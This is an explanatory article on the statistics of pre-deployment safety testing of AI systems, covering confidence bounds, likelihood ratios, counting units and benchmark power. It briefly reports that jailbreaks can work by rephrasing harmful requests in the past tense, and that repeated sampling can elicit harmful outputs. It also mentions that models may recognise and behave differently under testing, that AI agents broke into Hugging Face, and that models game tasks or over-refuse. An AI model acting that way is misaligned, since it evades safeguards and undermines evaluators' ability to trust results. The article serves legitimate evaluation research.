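# Statistical evaluation of learning and decision systems before deployment: methods and limits

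## Testing a learned system as a problem of statistical inference

Statistical evaluation before deployment uses a limited number of tests to estimate how a learned system will behave once people rely on it. A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data, such as a spam filter or a large language model, which is a network trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The evaluator typically observes a few hundred or a few thousand outputs, but the decision to release the system concerns millions of outputs that nobody has seen. The evaluator must therefore infer what the unseen outputs will be like from the observed ones, and this inference can fail in the same ways as any other inference from a sample.

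Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers questions about medication and expects one million questions a month. A failure is an answer that contains a dangerous dose. Before launch, the company wants to know how often the assistant will fail.

### Why evaluators sample

If an ordinary program caps the daily dose of paracetamol, an engineer can find and check the line of code that does so, but the medication assistant has no such line. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA report by van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), points out that a learned program takes some of its properties from its training data, whereas a classical algorithm keeps the same properties whatever data it processes. In a large language model, those properties are stored in billions of numerical weights. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular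 output, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

Testing every input is also impractical, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) therefore concludes that a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs must, in the worst case, try every input before it can confirm a claim about all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), there are about $10^{94}$ possible inputs of 20 tokens.

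The remaining option is formal verification, which treats the network as a mathematical function and tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, whereas a test checks only one input. It works, but only for narrow properties. The most widely studied one, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same label to every input within a small distance of a given example. This is much narrower than a guarantee that a system never recommends a dangerous dose.

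One recent proof does concern doses. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a small network to dose vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network has five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and outputs one number, the dose. Write $c$ for the concentration in the blood now, $f(c)$ for the dose the network chooses, and $C(f(c),t)$ for the concentration that this dose alone adds after time $t$. An automated solver checks that

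$$c + C(f(c),t) \le C_{\text{safe}}$$

holds at the moment when the new dose peaks, for every starting concentration up to the limit $C_{\text{safe}}$. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, then extends the result to any number of doses. By the time a new dose arrives the earlier ones have passed their peak, so what remains of them can only fall, and the same inequality applies again from the new starting point.

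This is a guarantee over an unlimited time, which no amount of testing could provide. It holds for a model of the body as a single well-mixed compartment, and for patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms. It covers only overdosing; Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate whether the network treats infections well. A similar guarantee would be much harder to obtain for the medication assistant, because nobody has a formula for determining which sentences of free text amount to a dangerous dose for the person asking.

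For language models, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt is acceptable, as judged by a fixed automatic checker. The method explores the tree of possible responses, most probable branches first. If the responses found so far include acceptable ones with a total probability of 0.70 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.10, the true probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.70 and 0.90, with no sampling error. The method needs the model's probabilities for each next token, and the guarantee is only as good as the checker's definition of "acceptable". The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so to draw conclusions about a population of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled prompts and reported a confidence interval.

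The evaluator therefore tests a sample. Van Wesel and Goodloe repeat the old warning that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and this remains true when the testing is statistical. A sample can support the weaker claim that failures are probably no more frequent than some stated rate. For a system that will answer a million questions a month, the decision often depends on that claim.

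### The vocabulary

The *system under test* is the learned model or decision rule being evaluated, together with everything that shapes its output. For the medication assistant, this means the model, its standing instructions and any drug database it consults. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring AI systems in businesses, lists eight components of a system under test, all of which must be specified to identify the system. If the company replaces the database after the test, it has a different system from the one that was tested.

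The *test distribution* is the source of the test inputs, such as questions a team of pharmacists writes. The *deployment distribution* is the source of the inputs the system will receive in real use, in this case whatever patients type at home, with misspelled drug names and no mention of a child's weight.

The *estimand* is the quantity that an evaluation is meant to estimate, such as the share of next month's answers that contain a dangerous dose. If $h(x)$ is 1 when the assistant fails on question $x$ and 0 otherwise, $P$ is the deployment distribution and $Q$ the test distribution, then the company wants the average $E_P[h]$ and its test measures $E_Q[h]$. An evaluator can report the second as if it were the first, and nothing in the data prevents this. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls it "target substitution" when an easier quantity takes the place of the hard one, and a score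 on a pharmacy exam would be a tempting substitute here. The mistake is common enough that NIST, the US standards agency, has written guidance on a mild form of it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark (a standard test set) from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The difference between two models can be statistically significant on the fixed questions but not on the wider set.

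An *upper confidence bound* is a limit computed from the test so that, in 95% of repeated tests, the true failure rate lies below it. Suppose the assistant answers 520 test questions and the evaluators find no dangerous dose, which is a *clean result*. The bound is then 0.57%, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for a widely used benchmark of that size. At a million questions a month, a failure rate of 0.57% would mean about 5,700 dangerous answers a month. The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests, not the probability that this assistant's failure rate is below the bound.

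The *likelihood ratio* says how much more probable a result is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{safe})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. If "unsafe" means one dangerous answer in 1,000 and "safe" means one in 2,000, Kaur's formula gives a ratio of 0.77 for the same clean result on 520 questions. An evaluator who had thought the two equally likely would lower the probability of "unsafe" only from 50% to about 44%. The clean result rules out very bad assistants but barely helps to tell a mediocre one from a good one.

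With *black-box access*, an evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, such as questions typed into the assistant and its replies. *White-box access* adds the weights and the internal activity, so the evaluator can also look for an internal signal that tracks, for example, whether a dose is too high. Access comes in degrees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November 2026 OpenAI promised four outside assessors resources that include source code, training data and model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

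### Judging the evaluator's tool

Each of these quantities comes from a tool with its own assumptions and errors. The confidence bound assumes that the test questions are independent draws. If a second language model scores the answers as a *judge*, the failure count depends on which dangerous doses the judge detects. *Meta-level evaluation* uses learning or statistical inference to answer a question about another learning or decision system, and its conclusions can be no more reliable than the procedure that produced them.

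Kaur points out that, in general, the harm rate observed in an evaluation depends not only on the model but also on how testers provoke the harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling plan. Changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same, though people speak of the rate as a property of the model. For example, if a judge overlooks half of all dangerous doses, an assistant that fails ten times in 1,000 answers will appear to fail five times. Testing 100,000 answers will only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

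After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they rated as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers still have to allow for the agents' errors when weighing the conclusions.

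Proofs have a milder form of the same weakness. In *Vancomycert*, the proof assistant accepts the solver's verdict as an axiom, with no certificate to check. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a solver bug could invalidate the result.

Well before language models were in wide use, engineers worried about whether one learned system could verify another. *Using Machine Learning to verify Machine Learning?*, a September 2016 Foretellix blog post on testing self-driving cars and similar machines, answered "mostly no". It recommended that engineers define what the system should and should not do, generate scenarios automatically, check the outcomes, and track which kinds of situation the tests had covered. It gave learned tools a limited role, such as producing realistic test images or grouping failures that share a cause. A reader asked in the comments how anyone would verify the test bench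 itself, and the blogger agreed that a learned verification system is hard to understand.

Evaluators have since done the opposite, mainly because human experts cannot read output as fast as models produce it. The reader's question has a partial answer. An evaluator can try the tool on cases where the truth is already known, for example by giving the judge 200 answers that pharmacists have checked and counting its mistakes. Kaur asks for a similar check when whole systems are tested, using a reference model known to have the fault to measure how often the testers' procedure finds it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the resulting rate.

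### Three conditions

According to Kaur, inferring from a test how a system will behave in real use requires enough data, test inputs that represent that use, and behaviour that generalises beyond the items tested.

The amount of test data needed depends on how rare the failure is. A set of 520 questions will almost certainly reveal at least one failure if an assistant fails once in 100 answers. If it fails once in 10,000, about 95 in 100 such tests will show no failures. The evaluator cannot make up the shortfall by repeating the same questions. Repeated outputs show how much the answers to one request vary, but they do not add new requests, according to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026).

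Representativeness is a different kind of requirement because a larger test does not improve it. Kaur argues that if the assistant fails only on questions about infants, and the pharmacists wrote almost none of these while worried parents send them all day, then even a clean test of any size places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Bounding that rate requires a further assumption that links $Q$ to $P$. The usual one is that test and deployment inputs are independent draws from the same source, which van Wesel and Goodloe say is always false to some degree for learned systems. There is evidence that the gap between test and deployment inputs matters in medicine. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. They give no rate, so the example shows that benchmark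 scores can miss such failures, but not how many they miss.

Generalisation beyond the tested items is the least obvious of Kaur's requirements. It would add little if the test questions were a fresh random sample of next month's traffic, since such a sample already supports a claim about the average over all that traffic. But evaluators rarely have such a sample. They have a fixed list, often a public one, and a model can do well on it by having learned the form of the questions. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have got past safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense. For example, an assistant that refuses to say how many sleeping tablets are too many might answer if asked how many were too many in the past. In a November 2026 paper described in Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued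 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly, in which case passing is weak evidence of how it will behave in any other setting.

### Evaluation and release decisions in 2026

Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations. Usually, a company repeatedly tests and fixes a system, then decides whether to release it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. The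 rule sets no failure rate or confidence level, so someone has to judge what the test results show.

OpenAI has since set itself a more demanding goal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. The paper describes them as an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

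Outside evaluators work on terms that the companies largely set. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that executives of six firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but that no law requires outside evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, while a voluntary standard in the field says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The assessors OpenAI announced in November will stay longer, but Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that their access is very narrow.

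More time would help evaluators collect more data, and wider access might help them choose tests. Their deeper doubt is whether test results support conclusions about how a system behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the settings of the test. But he also said there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not doing so in pursuit of a very long-term goal.

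## Stating the property, the unit of counting and the pass mark

To answer "Is it safe?" from a sample, an evaluator must first turn the question into a measurable quantity. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), this requires a rule for which responses count as failures, a distribution of requests, and the conditions under which people make those requests, such as how many attempts they get. The paper is about jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, but its scheme fits other tests.

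For the medication assistant, the estimand was the share of next month's answers that contain a dangerous dose. The company could make this exact by calling a dose dangerous if a panel of pharmacists would agree that following the answer takes the patient above the maximum, and by specifying that each patient gets one answer per question and is not trying to trick the assistant. But a definition can be exact and still irrelevant. As Chouldechova and colleagues note, an evaluator could define bad behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which has nothing to do with safety.

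### Four kinds of question

People who ask about safety may want to know an average rate, an average effect on outcomes, a worst case or a lasting disposition of the model, and the last two are not averages.

Let $p(x)$ be the *elicitation probability* of question $x$, meaning the chance that the assistant gives a dangerous answer when someone sends $x$ once. The average failure rate is $E_{x \sim P}[p(x)]$, where $P$ is the deployment distribution. The share of failures in a random sample from $P$ estimates this rate directly. Evaluators can also use an average that weights each failure by the harm it does, but few do. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 relied mainly or only on pass/fail proportions, while 36 distinguished levels of severity.

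The average also depends on how common each kind of request is. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of benchmark prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, 0.05% of queries were about self-harm and 0.14% involved hate or toxicity. Multiplying these rates gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hate or toxicity requests per 100,000 queries, so a twofold difference on the benchmark becomes a sixfold difference in use. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts of the same kind.

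A hospital might instead ask whether any question can produce a fatal dose. The answer depends on $\max_x p(x)$, which is not an average. A sample gives only a lower limit on it, because the test may not include the worst question. If the assistant always fails on one particular question that one patient in a billion asks, a random test of 10,000 questions will almost certainly miss it. A single reproducible failure shows that such a question exists, and much red teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) aims to find one. Ruling out such a question would require a proof. Sampling can estimate the chance that a specified kind of attacker succeeds in a specified number of attempts, but this is again an average and covers only that kind of attacker.

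Whether patients are better off with the assistant depends on its effect on their outcomes. Let $Y(1)$ be a patient's outcome with the assistant and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it. The estimand is the average effect, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$. Nobody can observe the difference for any one patient, because each patient either has the assistant or does not. If the company assigns the assistant to patients at random, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average effect. If the company cannot experiment, it has to use past records and make further assumptions.

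Grading more answers does not help here, since graded answers contain no information about $Y(0)$. On tests for biological weapons risk, the research group Epoch AI similarly wrote that researchers will probably need studies of people doing physical laboratory work with and without a model to answer the strongest sceptics. Asking participants how they would have done without the model is a weak substitute, because it yields their opinion about $Y(0)$ rather than an observation of it. In one biology exercise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, according to a passage of its system card (the developer's report on a model) quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

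The last kind of claim is about the model's dispositions. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models, where misalignment roughly means pursuing aims the developers did not intend. Such a disposition covers what the model would do in many situations, including some that no tester has created, and it is not the average of any population of outputs. Social scientists call it a *construct*, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly.

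Test results can still provide evidence about a disposition through the likelihood ratio, but the evaluator then has to say how probable those results would be if the model had the disposition, which requires a theory of how the disposition would show itself. Anthropic's argument therefore draws on its experience with earlier models and how it trained the current ones, as well as on tests. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that its model Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase risk. Redwood argues that neither current capability tests nor auditing games, in which investigators search a model for a planted fault, strongly support such claims.

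### The unit of counting

A rate needs a denominator. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with driverless cars. A fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash, so a count of crashes cannot show which of two fleets is safer. For a language model, the denominator can be the number of responses, prompts, conversations, users or months. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose and that failures are independent.

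| Unit | Answers per unit (assumed) | Chance of at least one dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | 0.01% |
| Prompt, sampled five times | 5 | 0.05% |
| Conversation | 10 | 0.1% |
| User, over a year | 100 | 1% |
| Month of service | 1,000,000 | almost 100% (about 100 expected) |

All five rows describe the same assistant, and their figures depend on failures being independent. If the assistant always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, sampling each prompt five times leaves the failure rate per prompt at 0.01%.

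Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, shows how the unit of a published figure can become unclear. The company tested the model on 328 harmful prompts, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that the model gave a response the developers considered harmful in four of those cases. Four in 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. The 1.2% is therefore a rate per prompt, although Anthropic scored 1,640 responses. Users receive responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response because Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful responses.

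Readers can only estimate a range for the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response in five was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. If Anthropic flagged prompts by some other rule, such as an average score, this range may be wrong. The report could have avoided this uncertainty by including the number of harmful responses.

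The unit can also decide which of two methods looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which one jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts and a rival on 31%. The study's authors had drawn 392 responses per prompt for the first method and picked the most promising one, but had drawn a single response for the rival. A prompt that works only once in 100 attempts will work at least once in 392 attempts with probability

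$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

The two percentages therefore estimate different things. To see how much repetition alone can achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful prompts without a jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its output randomness set high. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, though with a different judge.

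Anthropic recommends failing the model on a conversation if it gives an inappropriate response at any point, as Business Standard reports. One of its examples is a user who slowly turns a request for help with a widowed relative's love life into a romance scam, through messages that each look harmless. The rule is sensible because a good answer later does not undo a dangerous one, but it makes the failure rate depend on the conversation's length. If each response independently has a 1% chance of failing, about 5% of five-response conversations and 18% of twenty-response conversations will fail. Two laboratories can therefore compare these rates only if their conversations are about equally long.

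Kaur argues that when a tester adapts each question to the last reply, the unit of counting is the whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 such questions has run one trial. A second trial must start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed.

### Whether the measure tracks the property

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Without it, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

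Refusal rates are the standard example. They are easy to compute, but a model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score while turning away people who need comfort or a referral to someone who can help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a passage in which Anthropic counts simply refusing to talk to a person in crisis as a failure in its own right. The medication assistant could likewise reach a rate of zero dangerous doses by telling everyone to ask a doctor, including a parent whose child has a fever at three in the morning.

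Refusal rates can mislead in the other direction too, by penalising a model for harmless answers. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities; seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The developers of the prompt set had nevertheless reported success rates above 80% in that category as a failure by two OpenAI models to follow the policy.

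Anthropic's remedy is to measure both errors, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. This is an improvement, but someone still has to decide which response is right. Anthropic acknowledges that in conversations about suicide, the user's intentions are often ambiguous and the appropriate response is not always clear. It advises involving experts in the field.

An evaluator can borrow two checks from social science. Different measures of the same property should agree with one another (*convergent validity*), and they should agree more with one another than with measures of something else (*discriminant validity*). If the assistant's safety score rises and falls with its general tendency to decline questions, but not with pharmacists' ratings of its advice, the score is measuring reluctance to answer rather than safety.

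### The pass mark

Once the evaluator has a valid measure, someone has to say what result is good enough. Kaur derives a rule from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $C_R$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe system and $C_D$ the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and call their ratio $L = C_R/C_D$. Let $O$ be the odds of "unsafe" before the test, $P(\text{unsafe})/P(\text{safe})$. By Bayes' rule, a result with likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ changes these odds to $O\Lambda$. Releasing the system is the cheaper choice on average when

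$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{result})\, C_R \le P(\text{safe} \mid \text{result})\, C_D.$$

Dividing both sides by $P(\text{safe} \mid \text{result})\, C_R$ gives $O\Lambda \le 1/L$, and so

$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L \times O}.$$

Suppose a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the evaluator starts from even odds. Then $L = 100$, $O = 1$, and the pass mark is 0.01, so the result must be at least 100 times more probable from a safe system than from an unsafe one. After a result exactly at the mark, the probability that the system is unsafe is 1 in 101. The clean result on 520 questions has a ratio of 0.77, far above the mark, so it does not pass. It would justify release from even odds only if a wrong release were no more than about 1.3 times as bad as a needless delay. If "unsafe" means one failure in 1,000 and "safe" means one in 2,000, reaching a ratio of 0.01 takes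 about 9,200 clean tests.

The starting odds matter as much as the costs. If an evaluator puts the odds of "unsafe" at only 1 to 100, the pass mark is 1, and the system passes unless the result points towards danger. The decision then rests almost entirely on the prior belief. The choice of $L$ is just as open to dispute, because the company pays for a delay while patients bear much of the harm from a wrong release. Evaluators should therefore report the starting odds and $L$ next to the result. The rule also allows only two states and two actions, so it leaves out the option of releasing the system to a few hospitals first.

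Few release decisions come with such a number. In a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that outsiders cannot tell what higher number would have changed it.

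### Fixing the plan in advance

Kaur recommends *pre-registration*, which means publishing the harm categories, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before the release decision. Anthropic likewise tells developers to define what they want to measure before they test. This matters because an evaluator who has seen the data can usually find a favourable way to describe them. For example, if eight of 1,000 answers contain a dangerous dose, each in a different one of 100 conversations, the failure rate is 0.8% of answers or 8% of conversations. Both figures are correct, and a company that wants to launch will prefer the lower one.

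Choosing the analysis afterwards also weakens the evidence in a way that the pass mark does not reflect. Suppose an unsafe system has a 1% chance of passing any one analysis, while a safe system nearly always passes. A pass on one planned analysis then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.01, which is just enough in the example above. If the evaluator tries ten analyses and reports one that the system passes, an unsafe system passes up to 10% of the time, and the ratio rises to as much as 0.1. The increase is usually smaller because analyses of the same data overlap, but readers cannot work out how much smaller unless they know what else the evaluator tried.

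The same applies to the choice of test conditions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises researchers studying how a model copes with changed inputs to define the old and new inputs beforehand, rather than choose the change after seeing the failures. There is also a practical reason to choose the unit of counting in advance. Chouldechova and colleagues found that evaluators often cannot correct it later because they did not record results in enough detail.

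Anthropic's August 2026 report lists revised thresholds for two risks, the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Such a revision may be well founded, but readers can judge it more easily if the company dates it and says which results it had seen before making it.

A plan also cannot list failures that nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 benchmarks as tests for risks that researchers already understood, and only two as searches for entirely unforeseen ones. Testers should keep exploring, and a dangerous answer they find outside the plan can be reason enough to stop a release. But it does not give a failure rate, because the testers went looking for it. To estimate the rate, they have to add the new failure to a plan and test again on fresh questions.

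## How many tests it takes to bound a failure rate

Suppose the pharmacists have a set of questions that fairly represents what patients will ask, and the medication assistant answers all $n$ of them without a dangerous dose. If each answer fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The upper confidence bound $p_U$ is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of just 5%:

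$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so $p_U \approx 3/n$. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. At a million questions a month, that allows up to about 1,000 dangerous answers. To lower the bound to one a month, the company would need three million clean tests, as many questions as patients will ask in three months.

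Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the bound. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so about 4,600 tests without a failure give the same bound of 0.1%. Making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

### When the test finds failures

If the assistant fails $k$ times, the same reasoning gives the exact *Clopper-Pearson* bound, which is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

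$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

For 3,000 questions it works out as follows.

| Failures found | Observed rate | Upper bound | Dangerous answers a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% | 3,500 |

A company that finds one failure will usually fix it. The repaired assistant is a new system, and the 2,999 good answers came from the old one, so the count starts again from zero.

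Many evaluators use a simpler interval, the observed rate $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. But if there are no failures, $\hat p$ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even if the test had only 20 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a real benchmark of 20 questions about tool use, where other intervals extended outside the range from 0% to 100%.

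They also simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the method does worse near the ends. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.1%, a test of 3,000 questions finds at most one failure about 20% of the time, and the whole interval then lies below the true rate.

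Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval whose prior treats all rates as equally likely. They find the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary. For a safety bound, too wide is better than too narrow, and when the tests produce no failures, the Bayesian bound is almost identical to the Clopper-Pearson bound.

### What a clean result is worth

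An upper bound limits how bad the system can plausibly be. It does not tell the evaluator how far to change their mind, which depends on the likelihood ratio. Let "unsafe" mean a failure rate $p_u$ and "safe" a rate $r p_u$, where $r$ is less than 1. A clean result then has the ratio

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^n \approx e^{-n p_u (1-r)}.$$

If "unsafe" means a failure rate of one in 1,000 and "safe" means one in 2,000, then 3,000 tests without a failure are about 0.22 times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one. An evaluator who began with even odds would still put the probability of "unsafe" at 18%.

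Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean tests needed to reach any chosen ratio. Kaur tabulates these numbers for $r = 0.5$:

| What a clean result should achieve | Unsafe = 1 in 100 | Unsafe = 1 in 1,000 | Unsafe = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of "unsafe" | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Give an unsafe system less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
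| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The figures depend somewhat on the definition of "safe". If "safe" meant perfect ($r = 0$), the figures in the first, third and fourth rows would be about half as large. The second row would not change, because it concerns only the unsafe system.

Turned around, the formula gives the lowest failure rate that a test of a given size can say much about. If the most an evaluator can run is $N$ independent tests, and a useful result must reach a ratio of $\tau$, that rate is

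$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

Kaur takes 100,000 tests as the most that is feasible. With that many tests, even halving the odds requires an unsafe rate of at least 1.4 in 100,000, or about 14 dangerous answers a month from the medication assistant. Under the stricter pass mark of 0.01 from the earlier example, the rate is about 1 in 11,000, or 92 a month. Below these rates, Kaur advises evaluators to stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The figure of 100,000 is an assumption. A laboratory can send a model more prompts than that, but it is hard to write that many that differ enough to count as independent. The limit also applies only to testers who wait for failures to turn up. A method that makes failures more frequent in a known way can test for lower rates.

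Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure on the same test. For 520 prompts, the likelihood ratios are:

| Unsafe rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean result and a single failure carry equal weight when the unsafe rate is about 1 in 750. At lower unsafe rates the single failure is stronger evidence, and at higher rates the clean result is stronger. Kaur concludes that a clean result outweighs a single failure at a rate of 1 in 100. That is correct but easy to misread, because the ratio for one failure in the first row is below 1. An unsafe system would have failed about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence of safety, though weaker. By Kaur's formula, one failure is evidence that a system is unsafe only when the unsafe rate is below about 1 in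 375. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that is evidence of the opposite only when the unsafe rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

### Comparing two systems

Developers often want to know whether a new model is safer than the last one, and this takes far more data than bounding the failure rate of one model. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. Suppose the old assistant fails once in 100 answers and the new one half as often. To detect this with 80% power, at the usual 5% risk of seeing an improvement where there is none, the number of questions for each assistant is

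$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 3{,}679,$$

which matches Kaur's figure. The two assistants together must answer more than 7,000 questions, whereas 299 clean answers are enough to bound one assistant's failure rate at 1%. The cost comes from the denominator. The evaluator has to measure a difference of half a percentage point, and halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of questions.

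Kaur calculated the power of eight published safety suites for this comparison. None reached 80%, and the results ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

These figures describe the size of the suites, not their quality or what they measure. XSTest, for instance, uses harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too much. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to bound a failure rate at 1%, but only four have enough power to detect a halving when the old model fails on 8% of prompts. A suite can therefore be large enough to support one claim and too small to support another. A non-significant difference between two models on AdvBench is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because the test would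 miss a twofold difference more than three-quarters of the time.

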